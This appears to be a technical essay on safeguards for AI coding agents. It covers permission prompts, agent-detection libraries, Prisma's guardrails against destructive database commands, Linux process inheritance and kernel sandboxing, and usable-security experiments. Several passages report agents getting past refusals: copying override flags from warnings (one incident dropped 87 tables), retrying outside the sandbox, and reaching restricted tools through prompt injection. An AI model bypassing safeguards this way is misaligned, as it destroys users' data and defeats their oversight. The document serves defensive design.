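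An email draft is a minor action, and a request to write one arguably implies consent. But the setting did not do what its label said, and no other setting restored the missing prompt, so the only alternative was to block the tool. Users could discover this only by noticing that no prompt had appeared.

Claude Cowork told users that permission to delete files in a folder would last for the current task. New tasks started without the permission, but it was still active when users reopened the old task, and the researchers found no way to withdraw it within the app. They found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

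Of the five, only Codex is also among the coding agents compared above, and it did better on this point. Its automatic reviewer was off by default, and users could openly switch it on and off. When on, it applied to every tool in the session, so users could not let the reviewer handle routine file edits while approving network requests themselves.

Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 research proposals, published between 2024 and 2026, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They looked for three qualities:

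- **Little work for the user.** Twelve proposals kept this low, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the user's request.
- **A formal basis for the rules.** Eleven had one, such as labels that track where private data may flow.
- **Predictable enforcement.** Twelve enforced their rules without leaving the decision to a model.

No proposal had all three. Predicting the rules from the user's request is close to an ambient control, since the user never states a limit. This saves the user effort, but someone who didn't write the rule will find it hard to notice that it's missing or wrong. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and the commercial products did better on this. None of the proposals included a proof that its enforcement code was correct.

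The commercial agents tended to offer a choice between frequent prompts and a model that approves actions with little explanation. Michael and Roesner criticise both, because people who see too many prompts start to ignore them and a model's decisions are hard to inspect. They studied products from only two companies on a few small tasks, could not see the internal code, and did not test whether any sandbox enforced its limits. An operating-system sandbox is an alternative to both approaches, since it can limit what a command reaches without a user prompt or a model's decision each time, but only for actions within its scope.

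### Intended behaviour and installed behaviour

Anthropic changed several of the sandbox's rules between May and late November 2026. Older versions still follow the old rules, which the current documentation page describes only where Anthropic has added a note about earlier versions.

Manuals also don't show what people have turned on. According to Anthropic's pages, a Linux user without bubblewrap gets no sandbox, and `/sandbox` covers a single project. The pages don't report how many Linux users lack bubblewrap, or how many developers have run `/sandbox` in one project and then assumed it covered a second.

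## Tool documentation: safeguards that detect an agent from its surroundings

The programs that an agent runs can have their own safeguards, separate from the harness and its sandbox. If a safeguard is meant only for agents, the program must first detect whether an agent is running it. It can't do this from the command alone, because `prisma migrate reset` is the same text whether a person typed it or a model proposed it.

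### How a tool guesses who is running it

Most tools look for environment variables, which are named text values that a process holds and normally passes on to the programs it starts. Claude Code sets one called `CLAUDECODE`, and Gemini CLI sets `GEMINI_CLI`. Developers can make a tool recognise many agents by adding a detection library, which is ready-made code containing a list of these names.

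*is-ai-agent 0.5.0*, a library for the Rust programming language, checks for an AI agent in four steps. It first looks for the name of a known agent in two general-purpose variables, `AGENT` and `AI_AGENT`. It then checks dozens of product-specific variables. Next, it looks for a path on disk that identifies the agent Devin. Finally, it accepts a bare value such as `AGENT=1` as a sign of an unidentified agent.

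Some of the clues are incidental. Older builds of Cursor set the same variable for people and agents, so the library distinguishes them by an unusual setting for the pager, the program that displays long text one screen at a time. It recognises the OpenHands agent by a string in the shell's prompt. The makers of these agents could change either detail for unrelated reasons, and a detector that relied on it would stop working without an error.

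Some agents also set other agents' variables. Amp sets Claude Code's variable for compatibility, and Qwen Code inherits Gemini's because it is built on Gemini CLI's code. The library checks the more distinctive variables first so that it names the right agent. A safeguard only has to detect that some agent is present, so a wrong name does no harm, and a tool that has no specific check for Qwen Code may still detect it through Gemini's variable.

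### Two conventions and many lists

If every agent set the same environment variable, tools wouldn't need lists of the variables that different agents set. In *Proposal*, a developer with the username ianlet suggested `AGENT` for this purpose, modeled on `CI=true`, which indicates that a program is running on a server that builds and tests code automatically. The developer's reasons were that agents benefit from structured error messages, can process more output than people and can't respond to prompts.

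Vercel, a web-hosting company, promotes `AI_AGENT` as the universal standard instead. Its examples use the signal to adjust logging, count usage and turn on features, in one case experimental ones. A signal that makes one tool more cautious can therefore make another less cautious.

When sdairs introduced the library in *is-ai-agent for Rust*, only a few smaller open-source agents seemed to have adopted `AGENT`. According to the documentation for version 0.5.0, the Copilot agent in VS Code now sets `AI_AGENT` and OpenCode sets `AGENT`. A library can easily check both names, so having two conventions matters less than having agents that follow neither. Cursor once set neither variable, and in *Add AGENT=1 Environment Variable for Composer Runs*, a user on its forum complained that commands had no automatic way to distinguish its agent from a person. Cursor now sets its own variable.

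Each library's maintainers add agents as they learn of them, so the lists differ and keep growing. *is-ai-agent* listed 11 agents in version 0.1.0 and lists 30 in version 0.5.0. Vercel's list grew from six to nine. *agent-cli-detector*, a JavaScript library, lists 16, and its maintainers ask users to report any agent it misses. *agenthint*, which works in several languages, lists 22.

The longest list doesn't include every agent on the other lists. Of these four current lists, only agenthint's includes Aider and only is-ai-agent's includes Qwen Code, although Prisma's 2025 announcement named both. All four include Codex, which the announcement didn't mention. Prisma gave its six names as examples, so Prisma may well detect Codex too, but a Codex user couldn't tell from the announcement.

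Libraries can also differ in whether they recognise a new agent. If the agent puts its own name in `AI_AGENT`, agenthint recognises it because any non-empty value counts. The documentation for is-ai-agent guarantees recognition only for names on its list and bare values such as 1. A tool that fails to recognise an agent treats it as a person, and any safeguard reserved for agents stays off without a message.

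### A hint, "never as a security boundary"

The agenthint documentation for version 0.5.2, from November 2026, advises developers to treat detection as a hint, "never as a security boundary". It recommends detection for display choices, such as leaving out colours and progress bars, and rules out using it for authorisation, sandboxing or enforcing policy. Each result comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The library also has settings that force the result either way, which suits a hint but would be odd in a security control.

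agenthint gives Replit's variable a low confidence score because it is present in every Replit workspace, including those where a person is typing. The documentation suggests that developers who want to avoid false alarms set their own minimum score.

That adjustment would usually be wrong for a safeguard because, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, people notice a needless confirmation but not a missed agent. A tool that detects agents only to format its output can reasonably ignore weak signals, but one that is about to delete a database should probably act on them.

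Despite the advice, a check that detects most agents can prevent accidents, as long as nobody relies on it to detect them all. Prisma built such a check and later decided that it needed a stronger safeguard.

### Prisma's first safeguard

Prisma's `migrate reset` deletes a database, creates a new one with the same name and reapplies the project's migrations, the files that describe each change to the database's structure. Prisma intends the command only for development. According to Madden, the lead developer of Prisma 8, older versions suggested a reset whenever the database got into a state they couldn't manage. People followed the suggestion, and later their agents did too. Version 6.5 stopped offering resets.

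*ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* (Burk, 2025) announced in August 2025 that Prisma would also detect agents and require explicit confirmation before they could reset a database. According to Prisma's manual for version 7, after the tool blocks a forced reset, the agent should explain what it was attempting, warn that the data can't be recovered, establish whether the database is for development or production, and ask for the user's consent. If the user agrees, the agent records this in an environment variable and runs the command again.

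This safeguard relies on the agent's environment to show that an agent is present, and on the agent itself to report that the user agreed. Prisma can't distinguish real consent from a variable that the model set after misreading a reply. The first refusal doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but the model must cooperate for the conversation with the user that should follow.

The refusal still interrupts a model that tries to reset the database without taking the data into account. The rerun is also a separate tool call, so if the harness requires approval, the user gets another chance to stop it. Neither safeguard applies to an agent that Prisma doesn't recognise. In version 7, a force flag skips the ordinary confirmation, so an unrecognised agent that uses the flag resets the database without any prompt from Prisma.

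Eleven months after the announcement, Madden wrote that such hardening "isn't enough". He argues that agents aim for a command that finishes without an error. When a warning blocks them, the tool's message often includes the flag that overrides it, so they add the flag. He attributes one incident, in which an agent dropped 87 tables, to this pattern. He proposes removing the dangerous action so that there is nothing to override.

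Madden uses incidents to explain why Prisma changed its approach, but doesn't report how many resets the 2025 check stopped or how often agents got past it. Readers therefore can't tell from the post how well the check worked.

### Removing the command and marking the database

Version 8 of Prisma, which has no reset command, became the default download in August (Prisma, 2026). Prisma's *How migrations work* tells people who used to reset a development database to use `db update` instead. This command changes the database to match the project's current design and asks for confirmation before it loses data.

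Version 8 also no longer uses the shadow database, a disposable second database that earlier versions used to plan migrations. Prisma wiped it at the start of every run without asking. Some hosting companies don't let Prisma create one automatically, so their customers had to supply an address, and anyone who entered the address of a real database would lose its contents. A safeguard on the reset command doesn't cover this mistake, because the user has only asked to plan a migration.

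The other major change is a record that Prisma keeps inside the database. Version 8 identifies each version of a database's structure by a hash computed from its layout. Every migration lists the hashes it starts from and ends at, and the database stores the hash of its current structure. Madden calls this record the marker, while Prisma's *The migration graph* uses the newer name "contract signature". Before changing anything, the `db migrate` command reads the marker, looks for a chain of migrations from that hash to the intended version, and stops if there isn't one.

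Prisma illustrates this with two developers, Alice and Bob, who both start from version `4437973`. Bob adds a field for profile pictures, which produces `1a76a3c`, and Alice adds a phone number, which produces `5e1f082`. The team merges Bob's change first, and production moves to `1a76a3c`. Alice's migration can no longer run there because it starts from `4437973`, so she has to plan a new one from `1a76a3c`. Prisma would also refuse an agent that tried to run her old migration with the production password.

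This is a resource-side check because Prisma decides using a marker read from the database it is about to change. Unlike an environment variable, which describes only the caller, the marker describes the data at risk. Its value is the same whether the caller is a listed agent, an unlisted one, a script several processes down the chain or a person.

### Where the marker's protection ends

Madden lists a wrong connection string among the mistakes that the marker stops. The connection string tells Prisma which database to use, and the marker stops a wrong one only if the database it points to is in an incompatible state. Suppose the test and production databases are at the same version, and an agent has a new migration that deletes a column. If the connection string points to production by mistake, the marker matches and the migration runs. If production is a few versions behind on the same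 history, `db migrate` applies every migration it is missing.

Prisma's *Applying a migration* warns that the migration command runs destructive operations without a prompt, and that they should be caught during review. Prisma asks about each loss of data earlier, when someone plans the migration, and that person may have been thinking of the test database when they answered.

The initial check also reads only the marker, not the tables. A database that has tables but no marker counts as empty, so Prisma would start from the project's first migration. Another check would often stop that migration. According to Prisma's *db migrate*, each operation can test the database before it runs, for example by confirming that the table it is about to create doesn't exist. A failed run leaves no changes on PostgreSQL, but on MongoDB the changes from any operations that finished before the failure remain.

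A larger limit is that Prisma's command-line tool checks the marker. The database stores the marker but doesn't enforce it, as Amazon does with deletion protection, so the marker can't block the direct connections that Madden concedes no tool can stop. Prisma can detect some changes made that way afterwards, because the tables no longer match the recorded design. But a comparison of structure won't detect that someone has deleted every row if the tables are still intact.

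Prisma 8 has added database policies, which divide the work in the same way. The database stores rules for how it may change and what data it protects, and Prisma's commands follow them. On PostgreSQL, a command stops if the account running it can't read the policies, whereas Claude Code can start even if it can't read a company policy file. If a PostgreSQL database has no recorded policy, Prisma applies its defaults.

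Madden's preferred solution is to keep the credentials away from the agent. Prisma plans a service called the Migration Runner, which would hold the credentials and carry out migrations on request. The agent would have only a token for requesting migrations, so it would have no connection of its own to misuse. This resembles the go-between that Miller and colleagues described.

The service is for Prisma Postgres, the company's hosted database, so Prisma has a commercial reason to argue that warnings and ordinary credentials are inadequate. In September 2026, Prisma responded to concerns about its incentives with a promise to compete by improving its platform, "never by limiting or disabling the ORM" (the database toolkit). Its commercial interest gives more reason to question Madden's general claim that warnings don't work than to question the marker, whose behaviour anyone can test. Owners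 of other databases can get part of the same benefit by giving the agent an account without permission to alter or delete tables.

### Asking only when there is a terminal

Long before coding agents existed, command-line tools checked for signs that a person was present. A common sign is that the program's input comes from a terminal, where someone could type an answer.

On Unix-like systems, making a file read-only doesn't prevent its deletion, because deleting a file changes the folder that contains it. As a precaution, the `rm` command, which deletes files, asks before deleting a write-protected one. According to GNU coreutils' *rm* (2026), the manual page for a widely used version, it asks only if its input is a terminal and the user hasn't chosen the force option.

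If a harness runs `rm` without a terminal, the signal that triggers the confirmation question is missing, so the deletion goes ahead without a question or warning. A developer who has often seen the question in their own terminal could reasonably expect it to appear when an agent runs the command too.

The rule also confuses people when the prompt does appear. Wiersba (2021) reported to GNU that a script had hung while `rm` waited for an answer. He hadn't expected a prompt because the script's output wasn't going to a terminal, but `rm` checks whether its input comes from one. He planned to add the force option to his scripts, which would remove the prompt. He also suggested a time limit, after which `rm` would assume the answer was no.

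The same program has two other safeguards, and they behave differently when nobody is there.

| Safeguard in `rm` | When it applies | If there is no terminal and no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a write-protected file | Automatically, if the input is a terminal | `rm` deletes the file without asking |
| Question before every deletion | When someone adds the `-i` option | `rm` skips the file, because only a "yes" counts |
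| Refusal to delete the top-level directory | Always, unless someone turns it off | `rm` still refuses |

In the table, the explicitly invoked question is safer than the ambient one once someone has turned it on. The ambient refusal in the last row is safer than both because it doesn't depend on a terminal or on someone remembering to turn it on.

According to Prisma's *db update*, Prisma 8's `db update` command also asks questions in a terminal, one for each table or field whose data would be lost. In an automated job or a run marked as non-interactive, it fails and lists the unanswered questions. A general "confirm" flag doesn't count as an answer, and the command also stops if someone consents to a loss that isn't in the plan. This is stricter than the version Madden described in July, in which a single flag accepted every loss in the current plan.

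The error also lists the flags that would answer each question, so an agent could copy them into its next command, much as Madden says agents do with older tools. But that command would usually have to name each table or field it may delete, which helps a user or automatic reviewer checking it in the harness. The exception is a namespace, which is a named group of tables on PostgreSQL. If the new design drops a namespace, a single flag can approve the loss of every table the old design declared in it, without naming them.

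## Operating-system documentation: which controls reach subshells and spawned processes

Agent detectors read environment variables, and `rm` checks whether its standard input is a terminal. A process normally inherits its environment variables and standard input from the process that started it. One command from an agent can start a long chain of processes, so a safeguard in the last process works only if every earlier process passes on the variable or input that the safeguard checks.

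### What a new process inherits

On Linux, a child process starts with a copy of its parent's environment variables, according to *ENVIRON(7)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual. Changing a variable in the parent therefore has no effect on a child that is already running.

Bash, the shell on many Linux systems, passes only part of its state to the separate programs it runs. The state listed in Arch Linux's copy of the Bash manual includes open files, the working folder, variables, options, functions (named series of commands) and aliases (short names that the shell replaces with longer text). A separate program receives the open files and the working folder, but only those variables and functions that someone has marked for export. It does not receive aliases.

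GNU, which publishes Bash, defines a subshell as a copy of the shell process, so it starts with the parent's aliases, functions and variables, including unexported ones. Changes inside the subshell don't affect the parent, so a protective variable set there disappears when the subshell ends, and the next command runs without it.

A script differs from a subshell because a new shell reads it. An ordinary interactive shell loads a personal startup file, `~/.bashrc`, but GNU explains that Bash loads a startup file for a script only if a particular variable names one. Bash also ignores aliases in non-interactive shells unless someone turns them on, according to GNU's *Aliases*. Suppose a developer has an alias that makes the delete command ask for confirmation. The safeguard seems reliable because the prompt appears whenever the developer types the command, but a script deletes the file without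 asking.

GNU recommends functions over aliases for almost every purpose, and Bash can export a function to child shells. But an exported function works only in Bash, so it doesn't affect a test runner that deletes files directly.

Many of these settings also disappear when a command runs as another user, usually through `sudo`, which typically runs it as the administrator. According to Arch Linux's copy of the manual for `sudo`'s rules, `sudo` starts the command in a new, minimal environment by default because variables can influence how programs behave. Administrators can choose extra variables to keep. An ambient control that reads a variable may therefore stay off after a change of user, without an error.

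### How far each kind of control reaches

The table shows the coverage that the documentation describes. A dash means that it describes none, which doesn't prove that there is none.

| Boundary crossed | Shell alias | Shell function | Environment variable | Harness check on command text | Kernel restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subshell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Text only | Yes |
| Script in a new shell | No, by default | If exported | If exported | Text only | Yes |
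| Other child process | No | Only if exported and the child is Bash | If exported | Text only | Yes |
| Change of user through `sudo` | No | No, by default | A few, by default | Text only | Yes |
| Container | — | — | — | Text only | — |
| Remote machine | — | — | — | Text only | — |

"Text only" means the harness can check the command that starts the script, container or remote job, but not what runs afterwards. The three shell columns depend on exports and defaults that a developer may never have checked. The kernel column doesn't, at least while the work stays among the descendants of the restricted process.

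### Limits that every descendant keeps

Programs open files and make network connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. With seccomp, a Linux feature, a process can install a filter that the kernel runs on each system call to allow it, refuse it or end the process. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, child processes inherit their parent's filters, and the filters remain when a process switches to a different program.

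Landlock, another Linux feature, limits access to files, network ports and some other resources. Processes use it to restrict "themselves and their future children", in the words of Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)*. The kernel's own guide, Salaün's *Landlock* (2026), adds that a process can tighten its restrictions later but never remove them. Each new set of rules forms a layer, and an action needs permission from every layer as well as from the system's other access controls:

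allowed access = other access controls ∩ layer 1 ∩ layer 2 ∩ … ∩ layer n

The symbol ∩ means the intersection, which contains only what the sets have in common, so another layer can shrink the result but never enlarge it. For example, suppose a harness lets a test runner write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. If the test runner then starts a helper with a layer that permits writes to the temporary folder and `/data`, the helper can write only to the temporary folder.

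Some programs, including `sudo`, run with the powers of the user who owns them, no matter who starts them. *No New Privileges Flag*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a flag that prevents this. Once a process sets the flag, all its descendants inherit it, no process can unset it, and starting a program can't grant powers that the process lacked before.

An ordinary process must set the `no_new_privs` flag before it can install a seccomp filter or Landlock rules. Otherwise, a malicious user could run a privileged program under a filter that makes system calls return false results. The Linux man-pages give the example of a program that tries to give up its administrator privileges and receives a false report of success. Salaün warns that privileged programs running under unexpected restrictions may become confused deputies, the problem Hardy described.

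A harness check on command text does not similarly restrict descendant processes, because it covers only the command line the model proposed. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, once a subprocess takes over, the application can neither see nor control what that subprocess does.

Even the visible text of a command can be ambiguous. When Claude Code's sandbox is set to approve commands automatically, a command that begins by setting a variable still goes through the ordinary permission check because, according to Anthropic, the variable can change which program runs.

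System-call filters can have a similar weakness if they list what to forbid. The Linux man-pages warn that such a list needs an update whenever kernel developers add a dangerous call, and that a program can often bypass the list by expressing the same value in another form. They strongly recommend listing what to allow instead, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

### Where kernel limits stop

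Salaün notes that Landlock's file rules don't apply to files a process opened before restricting itself. By default, Landlock covers only the thread that enables it and any children that thread later creates, so other threads in the same program keep their access. Landlock can't yet restrict some file operations, such as changing a file's owner or permissions.

Coverage also depends on the age of the kernel. Landlock's interface has supported limits on TCP connections since version 4, but on UDP only since version 10. Salaün recommends that programs check the version and enforce whatever the kernel supports. If Landlock is missing, the guide's sample code prints a message and skips the restriction.

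The recommended pattern fails open. That is reasonable for a text editor or image viewer that adds a sandbox as an extra layer. It's riskier for a harness whose user gives the agent more freedom because a sandbox is running. Two laptops with the same harness and settings could enforce different limits, and the user wouldn't know unless the harness reported which restrictions took effect.

### Work that an existing service does

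A service is a program that is already running and waits for requests, such as a database server or the program that manages containers. When a command sends a request to a service, the service acts as what Hardy calls a deputy and uses its own permissions. Because something else started the service earlier, it isn't a descendant of the command and doesn't inherit the command's limits.

When a sandboxed command sends a request to a service outside the sandbox, the sandbox can only control whether the request gets through. Commands often contact local services through Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Anthropic warns that allowing sandboxed commands to use some sockets can give them access to powerful system services. It gives a similar warning about local services that don't require a login, because they can act outside the sandbox on a command's behalf.

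Claude Code's sandbox closes several of these channels by default. A sandboxed command can't connect directly to a server on the same machine outside the sandbox. On macOS, the sandbox also blocks the messages that programs use to control other applications. On Linux, however, blocking Unix sockets requires an optional seccomp component. The sandbox still starts without that component, and the `/sandbox` panel lists it as missing. A user who turned on the sandbox through a settings file might never open the panel and so not learn that the component is missing.

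Newer versions of Landlock can refuse connections to Unix sockets created by processes outside the restricted group, while still allowing connections to sockets created inside it. This works well for services that the agent doesn't need. If the agent does need one, the developer has to allow the connection, and the sandbox can't limit what the service does with the agent's requests.

Databases are the most important case for coding agents. An agent's command may only send a request, while the database server deletes the records, often on another computer with its own kernel. Restrictions on the agent's descendant processes don't apply to that server. The table's kernel column has dashes for the same reason, since a service may start a container and a remote job runs under a different kernel.

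### Subagents and background sessions

An agent can also hand part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code subagents run in the same process as the parent session and use its sandbox configuration, so their shell commands run in the sandbox whenever the parent's do. A background session runs in its own process, and its commands run in the sandbox only if its own settings turn the sandbox on.

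Whether the sandbox covers a background session can depend on how the user turned it on, though users may expect it to cover all delegated work. The `/sandbox` panel saves the choice in the project's settings, so it should also apply to background sessions in the same project. A startup option can turn the sandbox on for one session without writing to a settings file, but that option may not reach a background session. Turning the sandbox on in the personal settings file is safer.

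Anthropic gives similar advice about the variables that direct traffic through a company's proxy. It suggests putting them in the settings file "so that background agents get them too", or in the environment from which the user launches Claude Code.

Neither arrangement extends the sandbox to the file tools, hooks and MCP servers that run outside it. The sandbox also does not apply when Claude opens applications and controls the screen. Claude then works on the user's real desktop, where the main safeguard Anthropic describes is a permission prompt for each application.

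### How Codex filters variables

Inheritance can spread secrets as well as safeguards, because developers often keep passwords and access tokens in environment variables. Codex therefore filters the variables that its commands receive. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, which summarises OpenAI's documentation as of April 2026, gives the steps in order:

1. Codex starts with all the user's variables, a core set such as `PATH` and `HOME`, or none. The default is all.
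2. It removes every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, unless the user has turned this step off.
3. It removes variables that match the user's own exclusions.
4. If the user has listed permitted variables, it removes all others.
5. It adds any values that the user has set explicitly for commands.

The second step is an ambient control that filters variables by name. The default settings pass on a database address that contains a password if the variable's name includes none of the three words. Vaughan suggests also excluding names that contain PASSWORD or CREDENTIAL, which helps but still relies on someone thinking of every name. Starting with no variables and adding only those the task needs avoids that problem.

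Filtering can also break legitimate work. Vaughan describes tools that fail with an authentication error because Codex has removed their token without notice. The developer may then spend a long time checking a valid token.

Strict filtering can turn off a different safeguard. For example, a company might set a variable to make its database tools more cautious when an agent runs them. Codex passes the variable on by default, but if the company later switches to the core set to protect its credentials, the variable is dropped and the tools can no longer detect the agent. This produces no error, so nobody has a reason to investigate. The company would have to add the variable back explicitly.

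Claude Code's credential settings cover only sandboxed shell commands. Anthropic offers a separate setting that strips credentials from every process Claude Code starts, sandboxed or not.

### Accidents, persistent agents and attackers

A control can lose coverage by accident, or because an agent tries another route after a refusal, or because an attacker has given the agent instructions. The public evidence differs for each cause.

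Accidental loss of a control follows from the defaults in the manuals, so there is little doubt that it can happen. The problem predates coding agents. In *security bug*, Walsh (2014) objected that `sudo` discards shell functions. Walsh wanted to see at a glance which computer and folder a terminal was using and whether it was running as the administrator, and argued that awareness is the first line of defence.

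In *How to preserve functions in scripts for calling by sudo?*, on the same mailing list, todd explains that `sudo` discards functions because passing them on would let a user with `sudo` permissions subvert any Bash script. The default thus protects administrators from a serious attack, but it also removes a safeguard that Walsh relied on. todd suggests defining functions inside the scripts that need them. A safeguard defined there doesn't depend on what the environment contains.

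An agent can also lose a control's protection while simply trying to finish its task, and Anthropic documents some of this as intended behaviour. Claude can retry commands outside the sandbox. In auto mode, if a connection is refused, it can also rerun the command with the blocked host added to its list of allowed hosts, for the automatic reviewer to consider.

These are official routes. Madden describes a less controlled version of the same behaviour, in which agents add override flags after a warning. Both accounts show that agents look for another way after a refusal, but neither gives a rate. A check on command text blocks only the commands that match its rule, while a kernel limit or a database permission blocks the result however the agent tries to reach it.

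NVIDIA considers indirect prompt injection the primary threat. In this attack, an adversary plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a repository, a pull request or a reply from an MCP server. NVIDIA's security testers report that attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one, which defeats checks in the harness. This claim is based on their experience, and the guidance doesn't include counts. Security researchers have also publicly reported flaws that let agents or attackers get past a product's intended limits, and vendors have fixed some of them.

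NVIDIA treats three measures as mandatory against these attacks:

- limits on network connections
- a block on writing files outside the project
- a block on changing the agent's configuration files, wherever they are

The last one keeps attackers from rewriting the configuration of hooks and local MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA also recommends a virtual machine, since most sandboxes share the host's kernel and a flaw in that kernel could undo their restrictions.

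Exporting a forgotten variable may be enough for a tool that only needs to warn people. It offers little protection against an attacker, because a process controls which variables it passes to its children.

### Attaching the control to the process tree or the resource

A limit on an agent's commands is most dependable when it applies to the whole process tree, meaning a process and all its descendants. Running the entire harness inside a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic suggests, applies the limit this way and also covers subagents. Background sessions need a separate check because a background service may host them, and that service must also run inside the container or virtual machine.

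With this arrangement, the control needs to start only once, at the top of the process tree. Coverage below that point is the same whether a company default or a developer's command starts it, although the developer can still forget to type the command.

Limits on what a service does should be enforced by the service, as with Amazon's deletion protection or a database account that can't delete tables. Neither depends on a subshell or spawned process inheriting an environment variable.

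NVIDIA argues that operating-system limits should make lists of forbidden commands redundant, but that the lists may still help if someone has misconfigured the sandbox. The lists are also useful for requests to services the agent is allowed to contact, because a check on the command text may be the last one before the service acts.

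## Experiments with people: defaults, warnings and modes

Even a sandbox that covers every child process does nothing if a developer forgets to start it. Usable-security researchers have studied similar lapses among people who write login pages, edit text, browse privately and install phone apps. None of their subjects was supervising a coding agent, so the percentages don't carry over directly, but the experiments are still useful for learning where people go wrong and what helps.

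### Do people turn on protection unasked?

Developers are supposed to protect a website's stored passwords, rather than keep them as plain text, by combining each one with a random value, called a salt, and hashing the result, which scrambles it in a way that is hard to reverse. Ready-made code can do this, but usually only when a developer calls it, so it is an explicitly invoked control.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues asked 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn to write the registration code for an imaginary social network. The students had a full working day and received 100 euros. The researchers told ten students to store the passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks, which are toolkits for building websites. Half of each group used Spring, which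 includes ready-made password hashing, and half used JSF, which doesn't. The researchers scored each solution out of seven and counted six or more as secure.

| | Told to store passwords securely | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, with ready-made hashing | 4 of 5 hashed them, 3 securely | 0 of 5 hashed them |
| JSF, without it | 3 of 5 hashed them, 1 securely | 0 of 5 hashed them |

The ready-made code helped only students who looked for it. Five students had the code available but did not get the instruction, and none of them used it. One said he couldn't judge whether Spring would have supported him, "because I didn't look for it".

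Lack of knowledge doesn't account for this, since all five could explain hashing in some depth afterwards. The student who rated his security expertise lowest in the study, at 8 points out of 28, couldn't explain hashing correctly. He still stored the passwords securely, because he had the instruction and used Spring's code. A student with 23 points, the joint highest score, had the same code but no instruction and left the passwords as plain text.

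Three of the ten participants who received the instruction still stored plain text, and one of them explained, "I'm lazy." Two others believed their solutions were secure, although they scored only 1 and 2 points. These two had invoked a control but overestimated its strength, which is harder to notice than having no control.

Each group had only ten people. Seven students who were given the instruction hashed the passwords, compared with none in the other group, and a standard exact test suggests this difference is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.003). Four of the seven did it securely, again compared with none, but that difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.09). The instruction therefore clearly made students try, but the evidence that it made them succeed is weaker.

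Later studies give little support to the claim, made by some of the students, that they would have done better work for a real company. *Don't Blame Developers!* covers versions of the experiment with 40 students, with freelancers and with company developers. According to the summary in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), freelancers also ignored the security of stored passwords unless prompted, and developers who believed they were coding for a company seldom stored passwords securely without a prompt.

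These omissions differ from the forgotten flag in Norman's analysis, because a developer who forgets a flag had intended to type it, whereas most of these students never intended to add secure storage. A well-timed question can prompt that intention. In a pilot study, some students who hadn't received the instruction went back and added secure storage after seeing a question about it in the closing questionnaire. A harness could similarly show a prompt offering a sandbox whenever a session starts without one. The prompt would be ambient, but the user would still have to invoke the sandbox explicitly.

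The experiment didn't test a default, so it can't show that one would have done better. The researchers looked for a framework that hashed passwords unless the developer opted out, and found none. The nearest evidence they cite is Finifter and Wagner's analysis of web applications that professional teams built in a 30-hour contest. In those applications, automatic features were generally effective at preventing vulnerabilities, but developers didn't use the available password support.

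Developers may do better with an agent's sandbox because typing `/sandbox` takes seconds, while the students had to find the right code and fit it into an unfamiliar project. The sandbox also protects the developer's own machine, whereas password hashing mostly protects strangers. But some students assumed that a supervisor or security expert at a real company would check the work or ask for security, and agent users could easily make the same assumption about the vendor.

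### Warnings that appear by themselves

Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, tested an ambient alternative. They altered PyCrypto, an encryption library for Python, so that it printed a warning whenever a program used certain weak methods. The warning gave the line of code responsible, the likely consequence and a secure replacement, but didn't block anything.

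The study's 53 participants were mostly professionals and averaged almost 16 years of development experience. Each did two short encryption tasks in an online editor, using either the altered library or the original. The instructions described users in dangerous places whose devices might be confiscated, so participants had more reason to think about security than the Bonn students who were told nothing.

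The altered library showed 11 warnings, and developers made the code secure in 8 of those cases. In the other three, one developer tried to suppress the warning and two ignored it. Among participants with the original library, the warning would have applied in 22 cases, and only one ended up secure.

Overall, 50.7% of solutions were secure with the altered library and 26.9% without it. That comparison is less reliable than the count of repairs, because 90 of the 115 people who started with the altered library dropped out, compared with 34 of 62 in the other group. Only five of the 90 had seen a warning, so warnings didn't cause most of the dropouts, but the people who stayed may still have differed between the groups.

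The warning appeared in only 11 of the 22 insecure cases with the altered library. It recognised a list of weak methods but missed other mistakes, such as starting the encryption from a predictable value. Four participants also used a different family of encryption that the researchers hadn't covered. The agent-detection libraries have the same kind of coverage gap.

Developers may also assume their code is secure if they see no warning. On the encryption task, everyone who saw a warning correctly judged whether their own solution was secure, compared with 66% of participants with the original library to whom the warning would have applied. But on the key-storage task, 73% of judgements were correct with the altered library and 100% with the original. The samples are too small to show whether the absence of warnings misled anyone.

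A warning like this might do less for a coding agent than for a person. The model would receive it as ordinary command output and could adopt the secure replacement or ignore it. The warning also explained how to turn off future warnings, and Madden reports that agents copy override flags from such messages. Gorski and colleagues tested the warning only on people who were seeing it for the first time, so they couldn't measure how its effect changes with repetition.

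Their design drew on advice about warnings for ordinary computer users. *Listen to Developers!* (Gorski, Acar and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, asked 25 professional developers in focus groups what a console warning should contain. It recorded what developers find helpful, which may not be what gets them to fix the most code.

### Do people know which mode they are in?

Researchers can count mode errors in a text editor, because a letter typed in the wrong mode either lands in the document or triggers a command. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, used a simplified version of vi, an editor in which the same keys insert text in one mode and move the cursor in another. Twelve experienced vi users and twelve people new to it had to insert a short string after each of the 75 capitalised words in each text. A second computer interrupted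 them with a different task every four and a half seconds on average.

Every participant tried four versions of the editor. In two, the user switched modes with keys. In the other two, the user held down a foot pedal to insert text and released it to move the cursor. One version of each kind turned the whole screen dark pink while the user was inserting text.

Both the pedal and the colour reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. The method of switching accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in errors, depending on how strictly the researchers counted, while the colour accounted for 4% to 5%. With the pedal, people also resumed work faster after an interruption, which suggests they spent less time working out which mode they were in. The colour had no significant effect on that delay.

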